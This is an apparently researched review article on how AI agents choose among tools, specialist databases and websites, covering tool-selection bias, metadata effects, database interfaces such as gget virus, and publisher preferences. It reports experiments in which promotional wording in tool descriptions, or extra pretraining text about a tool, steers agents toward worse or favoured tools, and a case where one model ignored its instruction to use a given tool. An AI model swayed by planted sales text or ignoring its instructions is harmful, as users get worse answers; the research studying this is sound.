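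The researchers then scrambled parts of the text for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Replacing the tools' names with random strings had fairly small and erratic effects. Scrambling the descriptions mattered much more. Scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each group shifted Gemini's distribution of choices by an average of 0.419 on the same distance measure. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted it by 0.338, and in some groups the two tools traded places. But scrambling every description in a group, along with the text about parameters, made the choices less even. With less meaningful text, the models apparently relied on other cues rather than choosing at random.

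Agents may pick a tool partly because it is familiar from training. To test this, Blankenstein and colleagues generated about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification tool, such as blog posts and how-to guides, and continued the pre-training of Qwen3-8B on it. The tool's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and ended at 12.8%, still below the 20% it would have received in an even split. A provider that publishes a lot of text about its product online could therefore gain some business from agents, but this experiment doesn't suggest that it would take over the market.

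Blankenstein and colleagues propose a fix that separates judging which tools are suitable from choosing one. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and ordinary software picks one at random. In a test with 1,000 requests, over 99% of the tools the model listed were suitable, and it found about 89% of all suitable tools. For GPT-4.1 mini, the fix cut the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094.

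### Is an even split the right standard?

An even split is the right standard only if the tools are equivalent. Blankenstein and colleagues formed their groups by comparing descriptions, having GPT-4 remove tools that didn't fit and inspecting the result by hand. This shows that the tools are described as doing the same job, but not that they are equally accurate, fast or cheap. One weather tool stayed underused even after the fix, and the researchers suggest that the model may have had trouble using it correctly, in which case avoiding it was sensible.

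Even when tools differ in quality, choosing evenly among them doesn't necessarily help users. Suppose one of five tools is right 98% of the time and the other four are right 70% of the time. An even split gives right answers 75.6% of the time. An agent with an arbitrary favorite has a one in five chance of having picked the best tool, so its expected accuracy is also 75.6%. The even split spreads the risk, which is useful if many agents share a bad favorite. But an agent that could recognize the best tool and always used it would be right 98% of the time, and would score very badly on a measure of bias.

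If all five tools are good enough, an agent that always picks the same one does little harm to the user but more to the other providers, because developers on such marketplaces often earn money for each request. Blankenstein and colleagues found that some tools got up to ten times as many requests as others in the same group, which would mean roughly ten times the income. Users have more reason to worry if the cues that influence an agent's choice can also lead it to pick a tool that does the job badly.

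### Do newer models choose differently?

Newer models have since replaced all seven tested in BiasBusters. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports a similar test, run in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard that lets applications connect to tools from many developers. To avoid comparing unequal tools, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, so that the tools in each comparison differed in only one respect. They recorded which tool the model chose without running any of them.

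They estimated the effect of each difference with a standard model of choice:

P(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the version of the text being tested and 0 if it has the alternative, β is the effect of that version, and γᵢ is the effect of the tool's place in the list. Adding β to one tool's total multiplies its odds against an otherwise identical tool by exp(β). Parameters, the fields a model has to fill in when it calls a tool, had the largest effects. The median size of β was 3.82 for parameters, which multiplies the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for the name of the server offering the tool, which multiplies them by about 4.

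Li and colleagues compared two tools for sending email that differed only in whether the address field was called "to" or "recipient_id". The tool with "recipient_id" got 1% to 10% of the requests, depending on the model. When they renamed that field "receiver", the tool got 35% to 51%. A plausible explanation is that the models took "recipient_id" to mean an account number rather than an email address, which would make their choice reasonable. Blankenstein and colleagues had found that parameters mattered least, but they scrambled only the explanations of the fields, not their names.

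Tools also received more requests when their descriptions explained the parameters, which supports Anthropic's advice to developers to write detailed descriptions. List order still had a strong effect. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the one listed first at least 92% of the time. But a difference in what the tools could do could override list order. If the user wanted to copy someone in on an email and only one tool allowed it, every model chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

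Agents' preference for list position varies more in direction than in strength. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. In the test with tools for placing orders, the same model always picked the first tool when only the names or descriptions differed. Developers therefore can't correct for position by assuming that agents favor the top of a list.

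Wang mainly tested whether praise in a tool's description affects an agent's choice. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, chose between pairs of otherwise comparable tools, one of which was described as world-class, popular with developers, recommended by experts and sure to delight users. Adding these four kinds of praise raised that tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Adding a checkable technical specification helped about as much as adding one superlative. BiasBusters had found little connection between promotional words and choices, but it looked for correlations among 50 real tools that differed in many other ways, so it could easily have missed an effect that a controlled comparison would detect.

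Praise also led the models to choose tools that couldn't do the job. In one test, the task needed 15 web sources, and the agent could choose a search tool that returned at most 5 results or one that returned up to 20. Praising the inadequate tool raised the share of trials in which nano picked it from 8% to 68%, and mini from 0% to 43%. Praise never had this effect when a tool lacked the region or language the user needed, so the models seem to have had trouble mainly with comparing numbers. Wang chose this breakdown only after seeing the data, and the results cover just two small models, so larger models may well do better.

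Promotional descriptions can lead an agent to choose a worse tool, which is a more serious problem than an uneven split among good tools. A pharmacy chain could describe its own medicines tool as "trusted by millions" and attract questions that a plainly described database of drug labels would answer better. Wang found that listing each tool's limits in separate fields, without any sales text, raised nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88% when a numerical limit decided which tool could do the job. In an earlier, exploratory experiment with five models, labeling the promoted tool "Sponsored" lowered its share by 26 to 34 points in four of them. A warning in the instructions that some tools were commercial partners made a clear difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

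## Why do agents do poorly with specialist databases?

An agent can pick the right tool and still get the wrong answer from it. A specialist database may require exact codes, the right filters and several requests in a particular order, whereas a web search accepts almost any words and nearly always returns something. When an agent with access to a database answers from web pages instead, it may have avoided the database, or tried it and failed.

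### Specialist tools in place of web search

In *InfoMosaic-Bench*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much specialist tools help. They used AI agents to generate 621 tasks on medicine and biology, finance, maps, online video, general web research and mixtures of these subjects. They also gathered 77 tools, including ones that search medical papers, fetch company accounts and measure the distance between two places. In one finance task, the agent must find a technology company in Austin, Texas, that made a profit in the first quarter of 2025 and a loss in the second, and that fits clues about its revenue and share price.

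Fourteen models first tried the tasks with only a web search. GPT-5 did best, at 38.2%, and most of the others solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Du and colleagues then gave GPT-5 and another model, GLM-4.5, the specialist tools instead. GPT-5's accuracy changed as follows:

| Subject | Tasks | Web search only | Specialist tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 135 | 32.6% | 40.0% |
| Video | 100 | 36.0% | 46.0% |
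| Web research | 100 | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Medicine and biology | 83 | 53.1% | 43.4% |
| Finance | 100 | 41.0% | 30.0% |
| Mixed subjects | 103 | 41.8% | 39.8% |
| All | 621 | 38.2% | 38.6% |

The overall gain comes to about three tasks. Specialist tools helped with maps and video, where they supply facts that web pages rarely contain, such as the distance between two addresses. GPT-5 did worse in medicine and finance, although GLM-4.5 improved by 7 points in medicine. The paper reports GPT-5's drop in finance as 9 points, but the scores it gives are 11 points apart, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The larger changes amount to only 8 to 11 tasks each, so chance could explain some of them.

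Du and colleagues sorted the tool calls into four kinds: the agent used a tool incorrectly, for instance by filling in a parameter wrongly; it picked the wrong tool; the call worked but returned nothing helpful; or the call helped. Overall, most calls were unhelpful. Incorrect use was more common in medicine and the mixed tasks, where the tools have more parameters. Picking the wrong tool was more common in finance and the mixed tasks, which had the largest sets of tools. Together, these two errors caused 22.4% of failures.

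A larger set of tools contains more wrong options, and some tools are hard to tell apart. The 29 finance tools include "get_quote_change", which gets a stock's price change over different periods, and "get_price_change", which gets its price changes based on historical data. A person with only these descriptions would also have trouble choosing. Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that picks the right tool 95% of the time has a 60% chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row.

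This experiment doesn't show which source agents would choose, because for tasks on a single subject the researchers removed web search and supplied only that subject's tools. None of the finance tools the paper describes can find companies by city or by a change in profit. An agent could therefore check whether a company fitted the clues only after thinking of its name, which a web search might have suggested. GPT-5's lower score in finance may be partly due to losing web search, rather than to using the database badly. The agents had all the tools only for the mixed tasks, where both models solved two fewer tasks than with web search alone.

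The tasks also put web search at a disadvantage. Du and colleagues had an agent attempt each draft task by web search and had the conditions rewritten until the agent failed. This should have favored the specialist tools, so it's striking that they helped so little. It also makes the web search scores a poor measure of how useful web search is for ordinary questions.

### Counting viruses

*Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on a single source, NCBI Virus. Virologists use this US government website to find gene sequences, for example to check whether a diagnostic test will detect a new strain. For each of 120 queries, a set called VirBench, the agents had to find how many sequences met certain conditions, such as the host animal, the place and the date. They tried each query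 three times. The researchers had found the right numbers by hand on the website. The Claude and GPT agents could search the web and write programs to request data from NCBI. The other two, Biomni and Edison Analysis, are research agents with their own tools.

The researchers also built gget virus, a dedicated retrieval tool that turns a request into the right series of calls to NCBI's systems and returns the results in a standard form. They then ran the agents again, telling them to use the tool and giving them documentation adapted for agents.

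| Agent | Accuracy without gget virus | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Some of this improvement was built into the test, because the test counted whatever the website returned as the right answer, and the researchers designed gget virus to reproduce the website's behavior. The website can miss records. In one HIV example, it found 274 sequences and gget virus found 309, because the website's protein filter skipped names with different capitalization. But such details can't explain most of the weaker agents' errors.

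*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article for Anthropic by one of the researchers, gives an example of the effect of these errors. The task was to find Ebola sequences from people in Africa, collected between January 1 and June 20, 2014, with limits on length and quality. Although 266 sequences matched, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 in one run, 15 in another and 5 in a third, all from the same prompt.

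Luebbert's team then used the retrieved sequences to estimate when the viruses in the outbreak last had a common ancestor, which indicates roughly when the outbreak began. The sequences collected by hand gave January 2014. One of the agent's sets gave 1922, which is obviously wrong. Another gave April 2014 because it had no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started. A researcher could easily have accepted that date. These examples come from the weakest of the six agents, but even GPT-5.5 got nearly one answer in eleven wrong. Luebbert argues that this kind of work effectively requires 100% accuracy.

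### How a database misleads a program

NCBI's website has many filters that its interfaces for programs lack. A person can limit a search by sequence length, collection date or protein with a few clicks, but a program has to download a larger set of records and filter them itself. A search on the website for SARS-CoV-2 sequences released in 2025 that contain the surface protein returns 115,987 records. To get the same sequences, a user of one of NCBI's download tools has to download 9.2 million records in a 284-gigabyte file and then filter them. Without gget virus, the agents' accuracy dropped sharply when a query had more than three or four filters, and the median query had six.

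Fetching results in batches causes errors even when the filters work. NCBI's main interface for programs sends at most 1,000 records at a time, so a program has to keep requesting the next batch. If it stops early or the connection fails partway, the agent's count is too low. Agents made some of their largest errors on influenza A and HIV, which have more than a million records each.

The meaning of a field can also be unclear. One query was for influenza sequences from Korea. Three sequences met all the conditions, but their location field was empty and their region field contained only "Asia". The country appeared in the name of the virus, "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)". A virologist would probably recognize it, but a program that filters by location would find nothing.

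*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a similar problem with company filings. Researchers changed the source behind an agent's search tool without changing the tool's name, description or parameters. They replaced a commercial index of EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) archive of company filings, with the SEC's own search. On 137 records, the two sources gave filing dates one business day apart. The commercial index listed when the SEC had accepted the filing, and the SEC's search listed the official filing date. An agent that needed to know what a company had filed by a certain day could get different answers from two tools that look identical to it.

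Errors like these are hard to notice because they look like answers. An incomplete download still produces a number, and a filter on the wrong field produces a zero. Some VirBench queries have zero matches, so an agent can't treat every zero as a mistake. The same thing could happen with the woman's question about her pill if the agent searches a database of drug labels for "birth control" and the database matches only exact words. The search would miss the warning in the amoxicillin label, which uses the term "oral contraceptives", and the agent might then tell her that the label mentions no interaction. A web search would probably find pages with either term.

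### The cost of a bad interface

A bad interface makes a database slower to use and its answers less reliable, so it can affect whether a sensible agent would choose the database. In the earlier example, a database that was right 98% of the time and cost six times as much as a web search was worth using when the stakes, V + L, exceeded about 18. If an awkward interface doubled the database's cost to 12 and lowered the agent's accuracy with it to 75%, the threshold would rise to 220. The agent would then be right to use web search for most questions, even though the database's information was as good as before.

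A better interface can make a database easier for agents to use. Nasri and colleagues found that agents generally needed less time and fewer tool calls when they used gget virus. More frequent use after such a change doesn't by itself show that agents trust the database more, because it has also become easier to use.

### Preference, skill or interface?

Agents might do poorly with specialist databases because they prefer web search, because they lack skill, or because the databases have poor interfaces. If preference is the reason, agents should rarely use a database when they also have web search, but should do well when told to use it. If they lack skill, they should use the database but make mistakes, and better models should make fewer mistakes with the same interface. If the interface is the problem, the same model should do better with a better interface to the same data, and human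 programmers should also have trouble with the old one.

Agents' skill and the database interface affected accuracy on VirBench by nearly the same amount. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5.5 raised accuracy by 74 points with the same interface, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 the new tool raised it by 76 points. A preference for web search can't explain the results, because the prompts told agents to retrieve sequences from NCBI, and the programs that the Claude and GPT agents wrote could connect to little else. People struggle with NCBI's interfaces too. According to Luebbert, the SARS-CoV-2 request that takes an expert a few clicks can require several hundred lines of code.

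A good interface didn't remove every error. With gget virus, agents most often went wrong by incorrectly refiltering results that were already right. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro also ignored the instruction to use gget virus and went back to other methods, which could reflect a preference or just a failure to follow instructions.

Without any instruction, GPT-5.5 found and used gget virus in one of 360 runs, and no other run on that query got the right answer. The researchers hadn't offered the tool in those runs, so an agent would have had to know about it already or come across it while searching. Its rare use therefore doesn't show that agents dislike it. For a new or obscure database, not knowing that it exists may matter more than any of the three explanations.

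*Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) provides better evidence of a lack of skill. Each of its 380 tasks requires both a web search and a query in SQL, the standard database language. GPT-5 attempted 120 hard tasks eight times each. It solved 54% of them at least once, but only 27% of its attempts succeeded. Where it could use the two sources separately and compare the results, it solved 77.5% of tasks at least once. This fell to 40% for tasks where it had to use a database result to guide a web search, and 45% for tasks where it had to use a web result to guide a database query.

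These failures often happened when the agent moved from one source to the other. For example, an agent might correctly find a company's main battery supplier in a database, then search the web for strikes in the battery industry and return news about a different firm. Models see a great deal of SQL in training, so an unfamiliar interface probably isn't the main problem. The tasks required both tools, so we can't tell from them which one an agent would prefer.

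Better instructions can make up for some lack of skill. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to find the right specialist model and work out how to run it, as they would with a database. Specialist models are AI programs trained for one scientific task, such as predicting how RNA folds. The researchers varied the size of the agent's own model, its time limit and how much information they gave it, from the task alone to a full recipe. On all three tasks where the specialist model was the better choice, information affected the score more than the size of the agent's model did. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most.

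### When agents can choose freely

Agents don't seem to avoid specialist tools in general. Wiedmann and colleagues included a set of astronomy questions on which the general model scored 97% alone and the specialist model scored 67%. The agents would have done best by ignoring the specialist, but they used it in 99.8% of runs and averaged only 68.5%. Nearly all of them used it even when the researchers hadn't mentioned it in the task. However, the workspace contained specialist models, which may have led the agents to think they were supposed to use one.

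Agents can also use a specialist database very well when they have web search too. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked for 500 specific figures, such as a company's revenue in a certain quarter. Some agents had only web search, and others also had three tools for a financial database. With extended reasoning turned on, the accuracy was:

| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
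|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

The agents could hardly have improved this much if they had mostly ignored the database. The results probably differ from those on InfoMosaic-Bench because of the tools and the questions. The agents had three tools with clearly different purposes instead of 29, and each question named the company and the figure to find, so they didn't have to work out which company to look up.

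Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the company that runs the database. They took both the questions and the correct answers from the database, so it was certain to contain what the agents needed, which isn't true of most questions that users ask. Claude scored very low without the database partly because its web search returned only snippets, while the other two models could open whole pages and read tables in PDF files. In 55% of cases, Claude found relevant information but didn't commit to an answer.

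An agent may also know which source it needs and still fail to reach it. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 220 research questions of the kind professional investors ask and restricted them to publicly available data. SEC filings supported 39% of the criteria used to grade the answers, more than any other kind of source. Some models went straight to financial sources they remembered from training instead of searching for them, and these models had significantly more errors with web addresses. These errors look more like a lack of skill than a preference for web search, since the models had skipped the search.

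To test whether agents prefer web search to databases, researchers would have to offer the same records through both and make them equally easy to use, much as BiasBusters compared tools that did the same job. None of these studies did that. So far, the evidence that agents make mistakes with databases, and that better interfaces reduce those mistakes, is much stronger than the evidence that agents avoid databases.

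Newer models still get many finance questions wrong when they can search both EDGAR and the web. On version 2 of Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test that provides both, the best score on October 29, 2026 was 65.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. An overall score like this doesn't show whether an agent chose the wrong source or used the right one badly. *DSABench* (2026), which has 815 tasks and a registry of 303 databases, separately measures whether a search finds the relevant databases, whether the agent picks exactly the right ones, and whether it then writes and runs the right queries.

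Luebbert expects that agents could soon navigate awkward databases so well that tools like gget virus would add almost nothing to their accuracy. She would still build such tools, because an agent that has to work out how to get the data again for every request can be slow and expensive, and people will find it hard to check what it did.

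## Which websites and publishers do agents favour?

An agent that searches the web instead of a database has to choose among sites of very uneven quality. In June 2025 Anthropic described how it had built the Research feature of its Claude chatbot, in which a lead agent splits up a question and several other agents search for parts of the answer at the same time. In a blog post that month, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that human testers noticed early versions "consistently chose SEO-optimized content farms" over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower in the search results. SEO, or search engine optimization, means writing and arranging pages so that they rank well, and content farms are sites that publish large numbers of cheaply produced articles to get high rankings.

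Anthropic found that adding rules about source quality to the agents' prompts helped. In one of the prompts it published, which circulates under the title *research subagent zh*, the company warns the agent about news aggregators, false authority, unnamed sources, marketing language and cherry-picked data. It tells the agent to report any such problem to the lead agent instead of presenting every result as fact.

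The company gave no figures, so we can't tell how often the agents chose content farms or how much the rules helped. The observation also doesn't show that the agents preferred content farms, because the farms ranked higher and an agent that just opened the top results would have picked them too. According to foraging theory, that shortcut is a good strategy when the best pages come first, and content farms are designed to exploit it.

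### What AI search cites

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ordinary results with the sites cited by five AI search systems. They sent each system up to 4,706 queries on subjects such as politics, science and shopping. One of the five was Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above the ordinary results. On average, 53% of the sites that AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top 10 results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

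The sites the AI systems cited were also slightly less popular than Google's. In Google's ordinary results, 89% of the sites were among the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% for the AI systems. The system with the lowest share, a version of GPT-4o that decided whether to search, cited few pages. But when it cited one of the million most visited sites, it usually chose a more popular one than Google did. The two GPT-4o systems relied heavily on company websites and encyclopedias and made little use of social media and forums, which supplied up to 35% of the results in some other systems.

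Some of these choices were inconsistent. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the queries about two months later, only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews appeared in both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. A site's absence from one answer is therefore weak evidence that the system avoids it.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) also found little overlap between the sources returned by Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The average Jaccard similarity (shared sources divided by all distinct sources in the two lists) was below 0.2. At 0.2, two lists of ten would have about three sources in common. Ordinary search more often returned popular, government and educational sites, while the AI systems more often returned content that Google owns.

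Kirsten and colleagues measured rank and popularity, and a low-ranked page isn't necessarily a low-quality one. The academic PDFs that Anthropic's agents missed also had low ranks, so looking further down the list would have improved the agents' research. But a system that looks further down can also find worse pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the sources behind AI Overviews were, on average, less credible than those in ordinary results.

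AI-generated text makes content farms much cheaper to run, and newer audits have looked for it in the sources that agents cite. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Detection software classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos note that AI-generated text isn't always poor. The figure also doesn't show that the systems prefer such text, because it may have made up an even larger share of the pages they could choose from. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a test by Kakimov and colleagues that comes closer to showing a preference. On questions that could affect people's health or money, AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for rank.

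These audits cover finished products, in which a search engine, ranking software and a language model all affect what the user sees. Google and OpenAI, for example, may draw on different collections of pages, which would make their citations differ even if their models favoured the same sources. To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to show it the same material under different source names.

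### The same text under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues tested twelve models from six providers (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They prepared pairs of news stories and pairs of research papers with the same content in different words, attached a different publisher's name to each item, and asked the model to choose the better one. They did the same with products and online shops. They tried every pair of names and balanced the order, then calculated how often the model chose each name. A model with no preference would choose each name about 50% of the time.

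Most of the models had clear preferences, and larger models tended to have stronger ones. Models with strong preferences also largely agreed on the ranking, possibly because they had learned from much the same web pages. To test whether the models simply favor names that often appear near words of praise, Khan and colleagues counted how often the names of news outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high.

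The models' preferences depended on the subject, mostly in sensible ways. When recommending readings for a seminar, they chose the paper labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time if the subject was health, but only 19% if it was computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Some preferences were odd, however. For papers on computational linguistics, for example, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above the field's own workshop on machine translation.

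Khan and colleagues also asked the models which sources they considered better. These stated preferences were stronger than the ones the models showed when choosing between articles. The two rankings agreed closely for some models and sources but not for others. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, favored news outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when it chose articles. A developer therefore can't learn which sources an agent will favor just by asking it.

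To see what drove the preferences, the researchers replaced names with credentials. The models consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. They were less consistent about age, and stating how old an outlet was had a different effect from stating the year it was founded, although both give the same information. The form of a name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Agents that don't recognize an outlet's handle could also have trouble spotting accounts that impersonate it.

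In a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used reports on 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that pairs articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each event, the models had to pick one of the three articles. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist ones, and more strongly when they could see the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the models often picked right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. An apparent preference for certain opinions could therefore be a preference for certain publishers.

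Telling the models not to favor any news source barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it. Instructions did work in another test, where the models chose among Amazon sellers. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. Models may be better at applying a given criterion than at disregarding a name they have already read.

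### Choosing from real search results

Khan and colleagues made the competing texts equal in advance. In a real search, sites offer different things, and agents may choose a site often because it offers something better. To account for this, Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let agents search the live web and then compared only results that met the same requirements.

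The researchers tested 12 models on 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for accommodation and 2,536 for research papers. The agent wrote a query and received up to ten results, each with a title, an excerpt and a web address. It could then select any number of results or search again, but it couldn't open any pages. A separate model checked each result against each of the user's requirements, using only the title and excerpt with the site's name removed. It agreed with human judges 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

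Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lisbon with a pool, and one result from Booking.com and one from Expedia each show such a hotel. Song and colleagues ran the agent on every rotation of the list, as BiasBusters did with tools, so they could compare the two results at the same position, such as third. If the agent selected only one of the two when it was third, that source won the comparison. If it selected both or neither, they tied.

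A source's share of wins would depend partly on its rivals, since it is easier to beat an unpopular site than a popular one. Song and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that also serves to rank players who have faced different opponents. It gives each source a rating, β, with 0 as the average, and the preference score is

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν · exp(β/2))

A source's score is its chance of beating an average source minus its chance of losing to one. The parameter ν controls how common ties are. If exp(β) is 1.5 and ν is 2, the source wins about 30% of comparisons, loses about 20% and ties in the rest. Its score is 0.10, so the agent selects its results 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable results from an average source. The table gives scores in percentage points for four of the models.

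| Request and source | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products: Walmart | +24 | +11 | +15 | +25 |
| Products: Amazon | +16 | +6 | +14 | +27 |
| Products: eBay | +23 | +12 | +9 | −1 |
| Hotels: Booking.com | +15 | +6 | +13 | +10 |
| Hotels: Expedia | −9 | −6 | −8 | −21 |
| Hotels: Facebook | −42 | −43 | −49 | −43 |
| Papers: ACL Anthology | +42 | +38 | +30 | +24 |
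| Papers: arXiv | +28 | +29 | +27 | +25 |
| Papers: Medium | −23 | −26 | −21 | −11 |

Every model favoured some sources and avoided others for all three kinds of request, and the models mostly agreed. Among the four most common sources for each kind of request, only Amazon and eBay were favoured by some models and avoided by another. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, even though both are general retailers. In the Qwen and Llama families, the newer models had stronger preferences, so these preferences don't seem to be fading as models improve.

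Some of the scores are easy to justify. An agent looking for papers has good reason to prefer the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, to Medium, a blogging platform. A Facebook post can mention a hotel's pool and location without offering a room. The check on requirements wouldn't detect these differences unless the user had asked about them. Booking.com and Expedia do much the same job, so the gap between their scores is harder to explain.

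### When the better item comes from the wrong site

Song and colleagues then looked at pairs in which one item met all the requirements that the other met, plus one more. Among the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one item, they measured how often it selected the worse one, which they call an inversion.

Agents chose the worse of two items 19% of the time when both came from sources they neither clearly favored nor clearly avoided. This rose to 68% when the worse item came from a favored source and the better one from an avoided source, and fell to 2% when the sources were swapped. These figures are medians across models and kinds of request. Agents chose a worse item from a favored source most often in shopping, where the median was about 83%, compared with about 65% for both hotels and papers.

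Most models picked the worse item more often when the better one was on an avoided site and the worse one on a neutral site than when the worse one was on a favored site and the better one on a neutral site. A small hotel-booking service that agents avoid could therefore lose customers even when it has the best offer and no famous competitor appears in the results.

The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name itself. Song and colleagues classified sources by the agents' choices in the same runs, and a source could do well because its listings were clearer or had advantages the user hadn't asked for. Those advantages would also help it win against an item that met one more requirement. To separate the effect of a site's name from that of what it offers, the researchers had to change the name and keep the listing the same.

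### Hiding and swapping the sources

In the first of these experiments, Song and colleagues took the search results that eleven of the models had already seen, removed the web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website". They then restored the addresses, followed by the names. Restoring both raised the scores of favored sources by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sources by 5.9. In nine of the eleven models, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

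Hiding the sources weakened the preferences but didn't remove them. Agents may have guessed some sources from the listings' style, but much of the remaining preference probably came from real differences in content. Those differences are a reason to be cautious about any audit that only counts how often agents choose each site.

In the second experiment, the agent had to choose one of two items that met the same requirements, one from a favored source and one from an avoided source. Song and colleagues kept the titles and excerpts fixed and showed each pair with the original web addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders each time.

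For products, the models chose the item with the favored address more often than the other, by 19 to 65 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the favored address about 63% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick about 82%. The gap was 9 to 21 points for research papers and 3 to 24 points for hotels, though for three models the hotel result could have been due to chance.

Since the text was the same under both addresses, the address must have changed the agents' choices. The effect is larger than in the hiding experiment partly because the agents had to choose exactly one item. When two rugs were almost equal, even a slight preference for one shop could decide the choice.

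### When is favoring a source a mistake?

A source's reputation is evidence about things the agent can't check. The agents in Song and colleagues' study couldn't open pages, and excerpts often leave out the price or the size. Among the 20 sources each model saw most often, those with higher preference scores also generally met more of the users' requirements. The correlation was 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

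Suppose a user wants a rug for under $350, and an agent finds two suitable listings at different shops, neither with a price. If 80% of such rugs at the first shop cost less than $350, and 60% at the second, the agent should choose the first. If both rugs are listed at $300, the shops' usual prices no longer matter. If only the second shop's rug is listed at $300, the agent should choose that one, because a stated price under the limit is better than an 80% chance of one. An agent that still chose the first shop would be giving the shop's reputation more weight than the listed price.

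In the inversion test, agents did something close to this. The better item visibly met a requirement that the other didn't, yet agents usually passed it over if it came from an avoided source. Some of these choices could still have been reasonable. The model that checked the requirements counted one as met only if the title or excerpt showed it, so many of the "worse" items may have met it too. An agent might also have taken a shop's delivery or returns into account, though the user hadn't mentioned them. But these reasons can hardly explain a difference as large as 68% against 2%, and the swapping experiment shows that part of the preference depends on the address alone.

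Song and colleagues found that adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preference for the favored shop but did not remove it. Agents therefore seem to use a source's name to fill in missing facts, as a careful shopper would, but they also give the name some weight when the facts are available. Training could be one cause, since the researchers created a preference for an invented shop by training models on examples in which that shop usually had the better product.

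Khan and colleagues do not say whether the preferences they found are desirable. When two papers are equivalent, the reader loses nothing if an agent chooses the one from a respected journal, and the NEJM label is some evidence that expert reviewers have checked the work. The harm comes when the texts differ, as on AllSides, where source names changed which articles the models selected even though the models could read the articles.

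Some of these habits would help the woman asking about amoxicillin and her pill. An agent that avoids Reddit and favors medical institutions is less likely to give her an anonymous user's guess, but that preference wouldn't help it choose between the FDA's label and the CDC's table.

### Famous names and content farms

The agents that Anthropic described chose obscure sites written for search engines, whereas those in the two experiments favored well-known names. Several things could explain why the researchers found different failings. Content farms benefit from ranking high, an advantage that both experiments removed by balancing the order of the options. Many content farms also have names that a model would hardly recognize, so the names would have little effect on its choice. Neither experiment tested a Claude model, so the agents themselves may also differ.

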